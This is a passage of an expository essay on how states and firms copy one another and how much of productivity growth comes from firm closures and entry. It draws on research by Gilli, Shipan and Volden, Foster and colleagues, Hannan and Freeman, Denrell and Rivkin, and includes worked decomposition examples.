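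Fighter jets are hard to copy because many parts have to work together almost perfectly. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with one engine. If that is the chance on each flight, an air force with 100 such fighters, each flying 150 times a year, would have about 15 engine failures a year and might lose most of the planes involved. A stolen blueprint may show the shape of a turbine blade but not how to cast thousands of them without tiny flaws. Engineers learn such things on the job and often can't write them down. In an article for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote a former US defense secretary and his co-authors, who wrote of this *tacit knowledge* that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

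Robert Farley, who studies military technology, raises good objections in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). Governments restrict exports of military technology and sign treaties against its spread, which they would hardly need to do if complexity were enough to stop imitation. Legal barriers may therefore explain part of China's delay. Gilli and Gilli also say little about the arms trade, through which a country can acquire a weapon it couldn't design, as Brazil did. Simpler weapons such as missiles also spread more easily than fighters do, so a state that can't build a stealth aircraft may still be able to destroy one on the ground.

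China has also made progress since the article appeared. Its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and China now has hundreds. *Characteristics and Challenges of China's Absorptive Strategy in the Technology Race* finds that absorbing foreign technology did much to narrow the gap, but that China had not matched American capabilities. It argues that overtaking them would take original research. In December 2024, two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared in flight, neither an obvious copy of an American plane. Gilli and Gilli look right that copying an advanced weapon is slow and expensive, but this barrier delays a large, rich and determined state more than it stops one.

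### How researchers separate the motives

Wars and advanced weapons are poor cases for studying learning because there are few of them and they differ in so many ways. Researchers on policy diffusion instead compare hundreds of cities or states that face similar choices. The best-known attempt to separate the reasons for copying is *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), by Charles Shipan and Craig Volden. They studied the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000, when many of those cities were restricting smoking.

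For each year, they took the cities that did not yet have a given restriction and estimated how likely each was to adopt it. They then looked for a different sign of each motive:

| Motive | What should make a city more or less likely to act |
|---|---|
| Learning | Much of the state's population already lives under similar local rules |
| Economic competition | Customers could easily take their business to a nearby city with different rules |
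| Imitation | The nearest larger city has adopted the rule |
| Coercion | The state government has passed a law of its own on the subject |

Timing helps distinguish learning from imitation. A city that wants to resemble its larger neighbor will probably act soon after the neighbor does or not at all, while a city waiting for evidence may act years later. Shipan and Volden found signs of all four motives, and the effects of imitation faded sooner than those of the others. Larger cities were less susceptible to outside pressure than smaller ones, perhaps because they had the staff to study a policy themselves.

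This design is better than a map of who adopted when, but its measure of learning is weak. It rests on the assumption that a rule many cities adopt probably works, so a fashionable policy that achieved nothing would also score well. To find out whether governments copy success, researchers need to measure success separately from adoption.

Volden's 2006 study examined a health insurance program for American children, which each state could design within federal limits. He compared pairs of states to see whether one changed its program to look more like the other's. States were more likely to move toward those that had raised the share of poor children with insurance, which suggests that they copy what works. However, Frederick Boehmke showed in 2009 that comparing pairs can mislead. If many states are moving toward the same policy for their own reasons, each will appear to copy the states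 that adopted it earlier.

Governments also define success differently, so one that learns accurately from its neighbors may be learning how to stay in office rather than which policies work. Gilardi's 2010 study of cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries found that right-wing governments responded more to how earlier cuts had affected elections, while left-wing governments responded more to their effects on policy outcomes.

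Experiments avoid many of these problems, because the researcher decides who gets the information. In a study published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and three colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment they told a randomly chosen group of mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. These mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than the others to send such letters.

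No threat or prestigious model was involved, so this is unusually clean evidence that governments copy a practice because it works. It is also close to the best case for Sharman's conditions, because the letters are cheap, the results arrive within months, and earlier trials had already isolated their effect. Even so, many of the informed mayors did not adopt them.

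## How much of firms' progress comes from closures

Firms provide a better test of elimination than states do, because they die far more often. Census offices also record what factories produce and how many people they employ, so economists can estimate how much of an industry's progress comes from weak factories closing and how much from the rest improving. They estimate that closures and openings together account for anywhere from about 6% to more than half of productivity growth. Some of that variation reflects real differences between countries and periods, but much of it comes from the choice of method.

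### Four firms and five terms

*Labor productivity* is output per worker or per hour of work. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output relative to all inputs combined, including machinery and materials, so it doesn't rise just because a factory buys more machines. An industry's productivity is an average across its firms or plants, weighted by each one's share of output or employment.

A *productivity decomposition* splits the change in this average into parts. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, set out a version that many later researchers have used:

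change in *P* = Σ *s*₁Δ*p* + Σ (*p*₁ − *P*₁)Δ*s* + Σ Δ*p*Δ*s* + Σ *s*₂(*p*₂ − *P*₁) − Σ *s*₁(*p*₁ − *P*₁)

Here *P* is the industry average, *p* is one firm's productivity and *s* is its share. The subscripts 1 and 2 mark the start and end of the period, and Δ is the change between them. The first three sums cover surviving firms, the fourth covers entrants, and the last covers firms that exit.

Suppose an industry starts with three firms. Firm A keeps its productivity at 10 and raises its share from 0.5 to 0.6. Firm B improves from 8 to 10, but its share falls from 0.3 to 0.25. Firm C, with a share of 0.2 and a productivity of 5, closes. Firm D opens with a productivity of 11 and takes a share of 0.15. Average productivity, weighted by share, rises from 8.4 to 10.15, a gain of 1.75.

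| Term | What it measures | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within | Survivors' improvement, at their original shares | B: 0.3 × 2 | 0.60 |
| Between | Shifts of share toward survivors that began above average | A: 0.1 × 1.6; B: −0.05 × −0.4 | 0.18 |
| Cross | Whether the survivors that improved also grew | B: −0.05 × 2 | −0.10 |
| Entry | New firms, compared with the old average | D: 0.15 × 2.6 | 0.39 |
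| Exit | Closed firms, compared with the old average | C: 0.2 × 3.4 | 0.68 |

The cross term is negative because B shrank while it improved. Economists often add entry and exit together as *net entry*, which here accounts for 1.07 of the 1.75, or 61%.

In an industry with no entrants, the method gives the same split as Price's equation. The between and exit terms add up to Price's covariance term, which measures selection, and the within and cross terms add up to his measure of change inside survivors. The between term therefore measures what earlier sections called differential growth, and the exit term measures elimination.

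### Results for the United States and Britain

Foster and colleagues applied the method to American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987, when TFP rose by about 10% and output per hour by about 21%. Disney, Haskel and Heden (2000), in *Restructuring and Productivity Growth in UK Manufacturing*, used British census records of about 140,000 establishments a year from 1980 to 1992. Labor productivity rose by 4.5% a year, but TFP by only 1.2%. The table shows the percentage of growth that each term contributed.

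| | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US, TFP** | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| **US, labor productivity** | 77 | 8 | −14 | 29 |
| **Britain, TFP** | 5 | 15 | 26 | 54 |
| **Britain, labor productivity** | 48 | 4 | −1 | 49 |

Both studies also found that less productive plants were more likely to close. In the American research that Foster and colleagues review, this holds even among plants of the same size and age. In Britain, the pattern was clear for TFP, but it appeared for labor productivity only after the researchers controlled for a plant's size and whether it belonged to a larger company. The elimination view depends on weak performers disappearing more often, and the evidence for this is much better for firms than for states.

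Disney and colleagues report that "external restructuring" supplied about 50% of the growth in labor productivity and 90% of the growth in TFP. The 90% covers everything except the within term, so it includes shifts of market share among surviving plants as well as openings and closures. Openings and closures alone supplied a little over half of TFP growth. An alternative method that averages each plant's share over the period raises the within term from 5% to 18% and lowers the share from external restructuring to 82%. If we count the cross term as well as the within term as the plants' own achievement, because a plant may have grown as a result of its improvement, external restructuring falls to about 70%.

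Even so, the British figure for net entry is about twice the American one. One reason is the number of closures. Plants that had employed half of all British manufacturing workers in 1980 had closed by 1992, whereas the American plants that closed during the decade had produced 22% of output. Surviving British plants also raised their output per hour largely by cutting jobs and using more machinery per worker. This raised labor productivity but hardly raised TFP, which explains why the within term is 48% for labor productivity and 5% for TFP.

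### Why the estimates move around

In the earlier studies that Foster and colleagues compared, the within term ranged from 23% to 100% of TFP growth and from 79% to 120% of labor productivity growth. It can exceed 100% when the other terms are negative. Several choices produce differences this large.

One choice researchers make is how to weight the plants. American plants that became more efficient tended to increase their output but not their workforce, so the cross term is positive when plants are weighted by output and negative when they are weighted by hours worked. Steel is an extreme case. The average American steelworker's mill had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985, and the mills that shrank often became much more productive. Output per hour in the industry rose by about 30% between 1977 and 1987. The within term contributed 93% of that increase, and the cross term subtracted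 23%.

The length of the period matters even more. Plants that close within any one year account for about 2% of American manufacturing jobs, but plants that close within ten years account for about 28%. If a plant opened in 1981 and improved steadily until 1992, a comparison of 1980 with 1992 treats it as an entrant and counts all its improvement as entry. Year-by-year comparisons treat it as an entrant only in the first year and count its later improvement as a survivor's. When Disney and colleagues added up annual results instead, the share credited to improvement within surviving plants rose from 5% to 48% for TFP growth and from 48% to 76% for labor productivity growth.

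Which comparison is fairer depends on whether new plants are productive from the start. Disney and colleagues found that only five of the twelve yearly groups of British entrants had become significantly more productive by 1992, so most of the advantage was there at opening. American plants that opened between 1972 and 1977 were behind established plants in 1977, and the group then gained ground both because the weakest closed and because the others learned. Those that would close by 1987 had about 17% lower output per hour in 1977 than established plants, while those that would survive were only about 6% lower and had narrowed the gap to about 2% by 1987.

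Recessions also lower the measured share of growth that comes from improvement within plants, because weak plants close and the surviving ones run below capacity, which makes them look less efficient than they are. Using the averaging method, Foster and colleagues found that improvement within plants accounted for about 50% of American TFP growth in downturns and about 80% in upturns. In Britain, net entry accounted for 39% of TFP growth in the boom from 1982 to 1989, compared with 54% over the whole period, which included two recessions.

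### What a closed plant would have done

Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, object to the benchmark in the entry term. Foster and her colleagues compare a new firm's productivity at the end of the period with the industry's average at the start. In an industry that is improving quickly, even a mediocre newcomer will be more productive than the average firm was ten years earlier. Suppose every firm's productivity rises by 50% and newcomers identical to the remaining firms replace a fifth of the industry. Productivity would have risen by 50% without the replacements, but the entry term would still be 10 percentage points.

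They propose comparing newcomers with survivors in the final year, and closed firms with survivors in the first year. In the four-firm industry, the survivors' average rises from 9.25 to 10. Under this method, entry contributes 0.15 × (11 − 10) = 0.15 instead of 0.39, exit contributes 0.2 × (9.25 − 5) = 0.85, and the survivors contribute the remaining 0.75.

Melitz and Polanec applied both methods to Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when the country was moving from a planned to a market economy and value added per worker rose by nearly 50%. During those years 1,903 firms entered and 1,191 left. Entrants added 10 percentage points to labor productivity by the older method but subtracted 2 by the new one, because they were less productive than the firms already there.

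The American and British studies report the size and average productivity of the plants that survived, opened and closed, which is enough to apply the newer benchmark to their data too. The results are approximate because the published averages are rounded, but those averages reproduce the original net entry figures to within about three percentage points.

| Share of growth from net entry | Compared with the old industry average | Compared with survivors in the same year |
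|---|---|---|
| **US 1977–87, TFP** | 26% | about 6% |
| **US 1977–87, labor productivity** | 29% | about 11% |
| **Britain 1980–92, TFP** | 54% | about 13% |
| **Britain 1980–92, labor productivity** | 49% | about 16% |
| **Slovenia 1995–2000, TFP** | 26% | 6% |
| **Slovenia 1995–2000, labor productivity** | 32% | 11% |

Changing the benchmark cuts the contribution of openings and closures by at least 60% in every row. It would probably make a large difference in China too. Brandt, Van Biesebroeck and Zhang estimated in 2012 that net entry supplied more than two-thirds of manufacturing TFP growth there between 1998 and 2007, when growth was very fast.

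The two methods amount to different assumptions about how productive closed plants would have been if they had stayed open. Suppose a new plant with a productivity of 11 replaces one of the same size with a productivity of 5, while the survivors improve by 0.75. If the old plant would have stayed at 5, the replacement gained 6 points. If it would have improved as much as the survivors, it would have reached 5.75, and the replacement gained only 5.25. When openings and closures have equal market shares, Foster and colleagues' net entry term is that share times 6, and Melitz and Polanec's is that share times 5.25. The difference is small here because the survivors improved little, but it is large when they improve a lot.

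Anyone who believes in structural inertia should therefore prefer the older method, since on that view failing organizations would have stayed as they were, while anyone who thinks weak firms can usually keep up with the rest should prefer the newer one. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either assumption. Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev found in Israeli data from the 1980s that firms were already less productive than others several years before they closed, and called this the "shadow of death". This suggests that the failing firms weren't catching up, but they may still have been improving. The true contribution of net entry probably lies between the two columns, which for American TFP means between 6% and 26%.

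Neither column includes the effect of competition on the survivors. Disney and colleagues found that British plants facing more competition had higher productivity and faster growth, even after accounting for the weakest plants leaving the data. If survivors improve because new rivals threaten them, a ban on new firms would also reduce the within term. The threat of elimination can therefore matter more than the decompositions suggest, but the additional effect comes from changes inside surviving firms, as theories of copying from fear predict.

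### Shares, jobs and products

The growth that openings and closures don't explain comes from surviving firms, but not all of it is improvement within them. In Slovenia, Melitz and Polanec found that shifts of market share toward more productive survivors added 12 of the 50 points of labor productivity growth. In Britain, such shifts supplied about 40% of TFP growth by the older method. Selection can therefore play a large role even when closures contribute little.

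In 2015, Giovanni Dosi and three colleagues compared manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and found that selection of this kind was weak. Improvement within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts of share between them. A firm's productivity relative to its competitors also barely predicted its growth. Recent changes in productivity predicted growth better but still left most of the variation unexplained. Slovenia may be unusual because planners rather than customers had decided the size of many of its firms, so there were large gains to be made by moving workers to better firms.

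Hsieh and Klenow, in *The Reallocation Myth*, question whether moving resources to the most productive firms should be central to growth. If firms make different things, putting all of an economy's workers and machines into the most productive one would be wasteful. A town's best restaurant may be twice as efficient as its second best, but people still want more than one place to eat. Once each firm has reached a suitable size, shifting resources brings no further gain, so continuing growth has to come from innovation.

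They therefore try to measure who innovates. In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter used "creative destruction" for the process in which new products and methods destroy old ones. This process should affect employment, because a firm that takes over another's market hires many workers while the other shrinks or closes. A firm that improves its own product mostly replaces its own sales, so its workforce changes much less. Chicago Booth's *Why ‘Creative Disruption’ Is Overblown* contrasts a retailer that upgrades an existing outlet with one that opens a new store and drives out a competitor.

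*How Destructive is Innovation?* (2019), which Hsieh and Klenow wrote with Daniel Garcia-Macia, applies this reasoning to all private nonfarm businesses in the United States from 1983 to 2013. Very large job gains and losses were rarer than they would have been if creative destruction were the main source of growth, and firms less than five years old had a modest share of employment. The three economists conclude that most growth came from existing firms, and that these firms' improvements to their own products mattered more than creative destruction.

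Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, added data on when firms open and close plants and on those plants' market shares. They found that firms up to five years old supplied almost half of American growth from 1982 to 2013, three times their share of employment. Large established firms had a quarter of employment but supplied only a tenth of growth. Klenow and Li still find that most growth comes from firms improving products they already sell. The two findings are compatible because a three-year-old company that improves last year's product counts as both a young firm and an existing producer. New firms may therefore matter a great deal to growth even if destroying old firms is not the main way they contribute.

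The accuracy of these estimates depends on a model of how innovation changes employment. A rival that takes a firm's customers gradually over fifteen years would cause moderate job losses in any one period, and the method might wrongly attribute these losses to the firm adjusting its own products. Still, the method doesn't depend on either benchmark for entrants, and it also attributes most progress to continuing firms.

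### Copying, invention and profit

The within term, like the earlier list of 100 firms, doesn't separate copying from invention. Firm B's improvement counts as 0.60 whether the firm copied Firm A, invented something, bought a better machine or dismissed its least productive workers.

Among British plants that opened in 1982, the plant at the 90th percentile of TFP was at first more than four times as productive as the plant at the 10th percentile, but by 1991 the ratio was less than two. The gap may have narrowed because weak plants copied strong ones, but closures of the worst plants would also narrow it. Errors in the data can have the same effect, because a plant that mistakenly reports low output one year will seem to have improved the next. Research that Foster and colleagues cite found that knowledge of a new technology often took several years to spread among firms making related products.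 A ten-year comparison is long enough for much of the within term to be imitation, but the decomposition can't show how much.

Another problem is that markets reward profit rather than efficiency. Few censuses record physical quantities, so most productivity data use a plant's revenue, adjusted by an average price for its industry. A plant that can charge more than its rivals therefore looks more productive, even if it uses as much labor and material per unit as they do.

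Foster, Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson got around this problem in 2008 by studying American plants that made simple products, such as ready-mixed concrete, for which the census did record quantities. Physically efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, and a plant's survival depended more on demand for its product than on its efficiency. Concrete hardens too quickly to be taken far, so a less efficient plant with no rivals nearby can outlast a more efficient one with several. New plants also charged less than established ones, so studies based on revenue probably understate how efficient new plants are.

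That finding raises the estimated contribution of entry but weakens the claim that closures remove inefficient methods. It fits well with Alchian's test of positive profits. If a good location or loyal customers keep a firm in business, its methods survive too, and a better method can disappear when a firm without those advantages closes.

### Who closes the losers

A plant can close without its firm failing. In Britain, 84% of manufacturing establishments were independent, but the 16% that belonged to larger companies had 77% of the jobs. Disney and colleagues split their results by ownership. The table gives these results as percentages of growth from 1980 to 1992, using Foster and colleagues' method.

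| Source of growth | Labor productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement inside surviving independent plants | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Improvement inside surviving plants of larger companies | 45 | 4 |
| Opening and closing of independent plants | 16 | 13 |
| Opening and closing of plants of larger companies | 33 | 41 |
| Shifts of share among survivors, and plants that changed status | 6 | 42 |

Independent plants that survived contributed almost nothing to progress by improving. This estimate leaves out plants that joined a larger company or grew into one, and these may have been the best of the independents. Even so, the independent part of British manufacturing seems to have progressed mainly through plants opening and closing, as Hannan and Freeman would expect.

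Larger companies accounted for most of the openings and closures that raised productivity. If we count companies instead of plants, the 33% in the table joins the 45%, and up to 78% of labor productivity growth becomes change within companies. The opening and closing of independent plants, which is the clearest case of elimination and replacement of whole firms, supplied only 16%. (The 78% is an upper limit, because a company that went bankrupt and closed all its factories would also appear in the 33%.)

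A company that owns several plants may find it easier to close one than the owner of a single plant does. Among the larger British establishments for which Disney and colleagues had full data, independent plants closed at about a third of the rate of company-owned plants, after allowing for size, TFP, industry and date of opening. A company can move the work elsewhere and keep its best managers, whereas an independent owner who closes the plant has no business left. A company can also compare its plants directly, because it has all their accounts.

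The oil companies that Usher and Evans studied also adapted by replacing outlets. In Edmonton, Canada, between 1959 and 1988, self-service pumps and convenience stores displaced many old stations with repair bays, largely through closures and openings. So an outlet may be as inert as Hannan and Freeman claim even if its parent company adapts. The company doesn't need to turn a repair garage into a convenience store if it can sell one site and build on another.

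In American retailing during the 1990s, many of the stores that closed were independent, so their closure eliminated firms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in 2006 that net entry accounted for virtually all of the sector's growth in labor productivity, and that new national chain stores replacing much less productive independent stores contributed disproportionately. The chains' methods spread because each chain copied its own stores, so the growth depended on accurate copying within companies as well as on rivals closing.

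## Whether organizations can change, and what they copy

An oil company can close a repair garage and build a convenience store elsewhere, but an organization with a single site has to reform itself or stay as it is. Hannan and Freeman predicted that few organizations would change their core features, and that those that tried would be more likely to fail. If they were right, most of the improvement inside surviving firms must come from small adjustments. Otherwise, progress depends heavily on how well organizations choose what to copy.

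### The cost of changing

In a 1995 review, William Barnett and Glenn Carroll separated two effects of organizational change. The *content* of a change is what differs afterward, for example that a bank now lends to businesses as well as home buyers. It may help or harm the organization, depending on whether the new form suits the market. The *process* is the disruption of making the change. In *Organizational Environments in Flux* (2001), Haveman, Russo and Meyer explain that people spend time reorganizing instead of doing their usual work, and have to learn new routines and build relations with new partners. They expect the process to do harm even when the content is good.

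Suppose an organization with an outdated structure has a 6% chance of failing each year. If it reforms, its risk is 12% in the first year, 9% in the second, 6% in the third, and 3% every year after that.

| Years after the reform | Chance of survival with reform | Chance of survival without |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 83% |
| 5 | 71% | 73% |
| 10 | 61% | 54% |
| 15 | 52% | 40% |

After following such organizations for five years, a researcher would conclude that reform is dangerous, but after ten years would conclude that it saves them.

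There is good evidence that the risk of failure jumps when an organization changes. In *Resetting The Clock* (1993), Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett analyzed 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years and found that the risk rose immediately after a change. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll say that studies commonly find a jump followed by a gradual decline, and that research generally supports the basic insights of inertia theory.

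The jump in failure risk after a change supports the claim about disruption better than it supports the wider theory. If the risk later falls below where it would have been without the change, organizations can adapt, though doing so puts them at greater risk at first. Troubled organizations may also be the most likely to change. A newspaper that is losing readers has a reason to try something new and may fail whatever it tries, so the original trouble may have caused some of the extra failures after a change.

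Hannan and his co-authors explain the disruption as a cascade. When one part of an organization changes its rules, other parts no longer fit them and have to change too. Alfred Sloan, who designed the decentralized structure that General Motors adopted in 1920, later described how the company had to rework its product policy, coordination and finances to match. Each department misses opportunities while it reorganizes, so a change does more harm where departments depend closely on one another and respond slowly. But most studies record only a single change, not the others it sets off. Hannan and his co-authors therefore suspect that the gradual decline in risk may be an artifact of those studies' design.

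### Lenders and hospitals after new laws

Until about 1980, American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, mostly took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. Federal and state laws then let them enter other markets. A California law of January 1983, for example, allowed thrifts to put up to 45% of their assets into consumer loans. In a 1992 article on California thrifts, Heather Haveman argued that changing its core business can help an organization when its environment has changed drastically and the new business builds on what it already does. She found that diversifying under these conditions could improve both a thrift's financial results and its chance of survival.

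Haveman, Russo and Meyer later compared California's thrifts with its hospitals, which also faced new laws in 1982, using data on 1,301 thrift-years and 1,547 hospital-years. They measured how widely each thrift spread its investments over eight markets, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that a thrift whose score rose by 0.1 in a year (about one standard deviation) earned roughly half a percentage point more on its assets, in an industry where the average return was about 1%. They adjusted for the possibility that some thrifts had changed, then failed and dropped out of the data.

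When California made hospitals compete on price, they first cut services and took about five years to offer a wider range than before. Adding services brought no clear gain at first and was later associated with slightly lower profits. None of the hospitals failed during the study, so it can't show whether changing raised their risk of failure.

The thrift results look less favorable given what happened next. The data end in the mid-1980s, when regulators were letting many insolvent thrifts stay open. Between 1986 and 1995, about 1,000 of the roughly 3,200 federally insured thrifts closed. A risky commercial loan pays well until the borrower defaults, so short-term returns probably overstate the benefits of diversifying. Among the largest thrifts, those that eventually recovered had tended to limit their risks in the mid-1980s, while those that didn't had pursued fast, risky growth.

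*Governance Form and Organizational Adaptation* compares mutual thrifts, which have no shareholders, with stock companies during the same decade. The mutuals were slightly less likely to move away from home loans, but they still changed considerably and performed better overall. So greater readiness to change did not guarantee better results.

### Colleges that turned vocational

Hannan and Freeman used the university as an example when they set out their theory in 1984. They wrote that textbooks change all the time, but that replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extraordinarily difficult, because the curriculum is at the core of the university's identity and determines how it divides its money. In *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, Kraatz and Zajac (1996) studied almost exactly this change at 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to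 1986.

Many of the colleges made their curricula more professional or vocational. The main predictors of this change were what students wanted and local economic and demographic conditions. The change had no negative effect on enrollment or survival, and it often had a positive one. The colleges also became less similar over time and generally did not copy the most prestigious among them, contrary to DiMaggio and Powell's expectation that organizations in a field grow alike.

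A defender of inertia theory could fairly reply that few colleges closed in those years, so the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in risk. The defender could also argue that adding a nursing or business program is easier than abolishing philosophy, and that a college that adds one may leave its core untouched for years. But the additions eventually changed what kind of college many of these were.

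In 1990 the economist David Breneman counted only 212 true liberal arts colleges. His definition required at least 40% of degrees to be in liberal arts subjects. Three researchers later found that only 130 of the colleges still met his criteria, a 39% decline, according to the University of Washington's *New study suggests liberal arts colleges are disappearing* (2012). Inside Higher Ed's *Disappearing Liberal Arts Colleges* reports that only a handful of the 212 had closed or merged. Thirty-six had changed their missions dramatically, and others had added professional programs but changed less.

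Over 22 years, that is a loss of about 2.2% a year. If "a handful" means fewer than ten, closures and mergers account for less than 0.25% a year, and nearly nine-tenths of the decline came from colleges that survived and changed. Under inertia theory, one would expect the reverse, with this form of organization declining mostly through closures and mergers.

### Common, prominent or successful

The colleges responded mainly to students and local conditions, but many organizations look to others when deciding what to do. Pamela Haunschild and Anne Miner, in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (1997), distinguish three kinds of copying. In *frequency imitation*, a firm does what many others do. In *trait imitation*, it copies firms with certain features, such as large size. In *outcome imitation*, it does what seems to have worked for others.

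They tested the distinction on 539 acquisitions made between 1988 and 1993. A company that buys another usually hires one of several available investment banks to advise it. They measured the outcome by the premium, the amount by which the price exceeds the target's market value. Buyers generally prefer a lower premium. For example, a buyer that pays $60 for a share trading at $40 pays a premium of 50%.

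All three kinds of imitation occurred independently of one another, but buyers responded to outcomes only when they were very noticeable. According to Stanford University, where Haunschild did the research, buyers more often chose banks that had worked on low-premium deals. Some still chose banks that had worked on high-premium deals, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

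Buyers relied more on a bank's popularity when they were uncertain, for instance about the target's value. Haunschild also said in the university's announcement that uncertainty weakened learning from outcomes. Haunschild and Miner's published results are more mixed, with uncertainty strengthening some forms of trait and outcome imitation but not others.

Even a buyer who looks only at outcomes may learn little. Suppose premiums typically vary by 20 percentage points from deal to deal for reasons unrelated to the adviser, and one bank saves its clients 5 points on average. After four deals each, this bank would have a better record than an ordinary one only about 64% of the time. The study therefore shows that buyers responded to results, but it doesn't show that they ended up with better advisers.

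*Intra- and Inter-organizational Imitative Behavior* applies the same three categories to Japanese firms entering foreign markets, where a firm might choose between a joint venture and its own subsidiary. Later entrants tended to choose the same arrangement as earlier ones, more often than the costs of each would predict. Firms also tended to repeat their own earlier choices. These patterns suggest copying but don't prove it, since a host country's laws or business customs might push every entrant toward the same arrangement.

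### Copying to keep level

In a 2006 article, Marvin Lieberman and Shigeru Asaba distinguish two reasons why firms imitate each other. A firm may follow another because it thinks the other knows something it doesn't, or it may want to avoid falling behind a rival, whether or not the rival knows anything. American Airlines launched its frequent-flyer program on May 1, 1981, and United launched its own within a week, too soon to have learned whether American's program was profitable.

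Suppose a new product feature costs $10 million and has a one-in-three chance of appealing to customers. If it does, a firm without it will lose $60 million to a rival that has it, but if both have it, neither gains. Once one firm has invested, the other will lose $20 million on average if it does nothing and exactly $10 million if it follows. It should therefore follow, even though it thinks the feature will probably fail. Both firms end up $10 million poorer whether or not customers like the feature.

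The two reasons for copying lead to different mistakes. Firms that copy to learn can all follow a leader who was wrong, and each new follower makes the choice look better supported than it is. They would stop if they got better information. Firms that copy to keep level with rivals may already know that the investment is poor, so better information might not stop them. Each would gladly save the money if it could be sure its rivals would too.

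Lieberman and Asaba expect firms that have similar resources and compete in the same market to be more likely to copy each other out of rivalry, and firms that differ to be more likely to copy in order to learn. Whom a firm copies is therefore a clue to its motive. For example, a hospital that copies an airline's safety checklist is presumably trying to learn.

### Winners without the losers

Jerker Denrell showed in 2003 how firms can learn the wrong lesson even when their only aim is to find out what works. Managers mostly study surviving companies, because failed ones have usually vanished. Risky practices produce more spectacular successes and more failures than cautious ones, so they look good when the failures go unseen.

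For example, an industry has 100 cautious firms and 100 risky ones, and any firm that loses 20% of its capital closes.

| | Cautious | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Results** | All earn 4% | Half earn 20%, half lose 20% |
| **Average return of all 100** | 4% | 0% |
| **Firms left** | 100 | 50 |
| **Average return of those left** | 4% | 20% |

A consultant who surveys the 150 remaining firms will find that the risky ones earn five times as much as the others. Her data and arithmetic are correct, and a larger survey of survivors would only make her more confident. To compare the strategies fairly, she would also need the records of the 50 firms that closed.

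This complicates Sharman's argument that frequent elimination can make up for poor learning, because emulation can more than offset the effect of elimination. The closures in the example reduce the share of firms using the risky practice from 50% to 33%, but they also remove the evidence against it. If 30 of the cautious firms then copy the apparent winners, 80 of the 150 firms use the risky practice, or 53%, which is more than at the start.

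The bias is smaller where failures leave a record. A buyer choosing an investment bank can look up the premium paid in a disastrous acquisition as easily as in a good one. The bias is larger for new industries, in which many firms close before anybody has written about them.

### Practices that work only together

A firm may identify the right company to copy and still fail to reproduce what it does. In 2000 Jan Rivkin modeled a strategy as a set of decisions, each of which may affect how well the others work. Thirty yes-or-no decisions allow over a billion combinations, far too many to try.

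When the decisions are independent, a firm that copies 27 of the 30 correctly gets 90% of the benefit. When they interlock, one error can spoil decisions that the firm copied correctly. If an imitator has a 90% chance of getting each decision right, it has only about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right. It may then try to correct its errors one at a time, but changing any single decision may make things worse. Like Alchian's grasshopper at the top of the wrong rock, the firm is then stuck with a combination that performs worse than the original.

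In the 1990s, Continental Airlines tried to compete with Southwest, a low-fare airline, by copying part of its model. Southwest flew short routes with one type of aircraft, served no meals, assigned no seats and turned its planes around quickly. Continental created a service called Continental Lite that cut fares and dropped meals and first class, but it ran this alongside its full-service airline and still had to handle a mixed fleet and connecting baggage. Its planes couldn't turn around as fast as Southwest's, and it ended the service in 1995.

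Rivkin's argument helps explain why the retail chains in the last section spread their methods mainly by opening their own stores. In a follow-up article in 2001, he argued that a company reproducing its own strategy has the greatest advantage over imitators when the strategy is moderately complex. Anyone can copy a simple strategy, and a very complex one is hard even for its owner to reproduce. With a moderately complex strategy, the company can use its access to the original to correct small errors that would make an outsider's copy fail.

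Elimination should matter most when an improvement depends on interlocking practices, which are hard to copy. Firms that lack a simple improvement can copy it and survive. If nobody can copy an improvement, it spreads only if the firm that has it grows at the others' expense.

### Fashions

David Strang and Michael Macy asked in 2001 whether firms that pay attention to results could still produce fads. In their computer simulations, a firm doing badly adopted a practice used by the most successful firms. If its results stayed poor, it dropped the practice and looked to them again. Even worthless practices spread in waves and then were abandoned.

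Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 5% chance of an outstanding year, and a practice has no effect on this chance. If 100 firms use it, about five of them will have an outstanding year, and a business magazine can write about them. If 500 use it, there will be about 25 such stories, so the evidence seems to grow as the practice spreads. The success rate would be about 5% among both users and non-users, but few readers of success stories look up the firms that succeeded without the practice. Most users will have an ordinary or bad year. As they abandon the practice, fewer success stories appear, and another practice replaces it.

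Many large American companies adopted quality circles, groups of workers who met to suggest improvements, in the early 1980s because Japanese manufacturers were doing well with them. Most of the companies dropped them within several years. It is hard to tell whether the circles didn't work or the companies gave up on them too soon, because companies also drop good practices after an unlucky year.

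This error can occur even when no firm fails, so records of failed firms would not be enough to prevent it. Firms would also need to know how ordinary users of the practice did, and how similar firms did without it. Few managers can make that comparison by watching their rivals, though they can sometimes run their own trial.

### Weaving mills near Mumbai

Firms can also ignore practices that would be profitable. Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, on large Indian companies that wove cotton fabric near Mumbai. A typical company had about 270 employees. Many kept no useful record of defects or of why their machines stopped, and had unsorted yarn piled in storerooms.

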